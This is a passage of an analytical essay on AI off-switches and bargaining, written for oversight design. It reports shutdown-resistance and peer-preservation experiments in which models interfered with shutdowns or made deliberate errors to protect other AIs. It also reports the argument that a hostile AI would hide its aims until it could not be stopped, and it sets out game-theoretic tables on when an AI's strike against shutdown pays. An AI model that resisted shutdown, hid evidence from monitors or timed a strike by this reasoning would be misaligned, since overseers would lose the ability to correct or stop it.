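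The first assumption behind this result is that the human decides well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, proposing the plan is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting alone only when e is below 40%, so careless use of the switch is harmful in this game too. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, it will defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to defer.

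The second assumption, that the robot has no goals of its own, matters more for bargaining because Salib and Goldstein's AI does have its own goals. An AI that wanted chips for its own purposes could be very unsure what people wanted and still have no reason to let them switch it off.

### What the shutdown experiments found

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of questions. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next question would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and may be hard to eliminate.

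*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also argues that resistance in some situations is not enough evidence that models would resist in ways that cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Palisade's test. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting when the researchers told it that complying with the shutdown took priority.

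Later experiments tested whether models would protect each other. Potter and colleagues (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks that could lead to the shutdown of another AI. All eight sometimes protected the other AI, for instance by making deliberate errors or interfering with the shutdown, although their instructions did not mention protecting it. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the other AI from documents they found during the task.

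The reported rates vary widely. *AI models secretly protect peers* gives top rates of 99.7% and 97%, while *AI models deceive protect their own kind* gives a range from 35% to nearly 100%, depending on the relationship between the models. Both are secondhand accounts on little-known websites, so their exact figures are less reliable than the general finding, which other researchers have reproduced. In that replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI that might be shut down, which suggests a general reluctance to cause harm more than loyalty among AIs. *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that the models may be copying human loyalty or applying their safety training too broadly.

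Some critics suspect that the models recognized the scenarios as artificial. Yujin Potter replied that the researchers "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation", according to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. The follow-up paper *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reproduced the behavior inside two real programming tools. That setting is more realistic, but the result doesn't establish what causes the behavior.

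People who rely on one AI to monitor another will miss a breach if the monitor hides the evidence, even if it does so out of misplaced kindness. Authorizers who take an AI's advice about renewing licenses would have the same problem.

These experiments don't directly test the strike-first argument. Researchers could do that by telling models that well-behaved systems face a 0%, 5% or 25% chance of shutdown and seeing whether resistance rises with the risk.

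### An AI that waits until the switch no longer matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a capable AI with hostile aims would hide them while people could still stop it. It would behave well, gather resources and act once the switch no longer mattered. The threat of a shutdown would then only delay hostile action, and people could infer little from years of good behavior about what the AI would do later.

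The strongest reply is that hiding for so long is difficult. The AI would have to judge correctly when the switch had stopped mattering, and weaker systems before it would probably act too early and warn people. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of discovering the AI's plans in each period, it would have only a 36% chance of staying hidden for 20 periods. It might also have to act before its owner replaced it. Expiring licenses and surprise inspections apply to well-behaved systems too, so they would make the AI's position harder even if nobody had caught it.

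The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 lend some support to this reply, because they left plenty of evidence long before they could have resisted a determined shutdown. But OpenAI was slow to act on that evidence, and the failures people notice come from systems that hid badly. An early warning is likely enough to be worth preparing for, but people can't count on getting one.

Officials' fear that an AI has a hidden plan can also make a strike by the AI more likely. If they don't count good conduct as evidence of honesty, they may shut down honest systems as a precaution. In the earlier example, a higher risk of arbitrary shutdown makes striking more attractive.

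### Reassurance and what it costs

Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others have warned that giving AIs rights would make an off switch harder to justify. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) replies that American law could allow one even if courts recognized some future AI as a person. Alexander and Simon distinguish permanent deletion from a pause in which people preserve the AI's weights and current state. Courts already allow quarantine and pretrial detention, which restrict a person's liberty without ending their life. They argue that an AI would lose less by accepting a pause than by resisting it if the law guaranteed that every pause would be reversible, subject to review and generally limited in time.

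Salib and Goldstein's objection also applies here, since people could repeal the guarantee when it became inconvenient. Preserved weights are also of little use to an AI with unfinished goals if nobody runs them again. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but keeping the weights does not commit it to running them again.

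A pause also punishes less than a permanent shutdown. In the strike-first example, suppose the risk of a mistaken shutdown is 10% per period:

| Length of every shutdown | A strike pays if its chance of success is above | Loss to the AI from a shutdown after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 35% | 53 |
| 5 periods | 49% | 30 |
| 1 period | 61% | 9 |

Short pauses reassure an honest AI but barely deter a dishonest one. Officials could increase both reassurance and deterrence by pausing the AI for one period on suspicion and shutting it down permanently only after proving a breach. The strike threshold would then be 61%, and the AI would lose 92 if a breach were proven. This works only if investigators can tell an honest AI from a dishonest one within that period.

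Stating the conditions for a shutdown would also reassure an AI, but it could then do harm that fell just short of those conditions or that nobody had thought to list. A general emergency clause would close some of these gaps but bring back some of the uncertainty about when the AI could be shut down. If the AI had a right to notice and a hearing before any shutdown, it could use the delay to prepare. Alexander and Simon note that the law already suspends some procedural rights when a threat to the public is immediate, so officials could pause a dangerous AI first and hold the hearing afterward.

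Requiring several key holders to agree would prevent one official from shutting down an AI on a whim. Suppose each holder votes independently, wrongly choosing a permanent shutdown 10% of the time and rightly choosing one after a breach 80% of the time.

| Who must agree to a shutdown | Risk of a mistaken shutdown per period | A strike pays if its chance of success is above | Chance of a shutdown after a breach |
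|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 35% | 80% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 53% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 66% | 51% |

In this example, a majority rule strengthens both the assurance and the threat, while unanimity adds a little more assurance but makes the threat much weaker. As with license authorizers, the majority's advantage shrinks if the holders don't decide independently. Assembling a majority also takes longer than reaching one official, which matters if the AI has already begun to strike.
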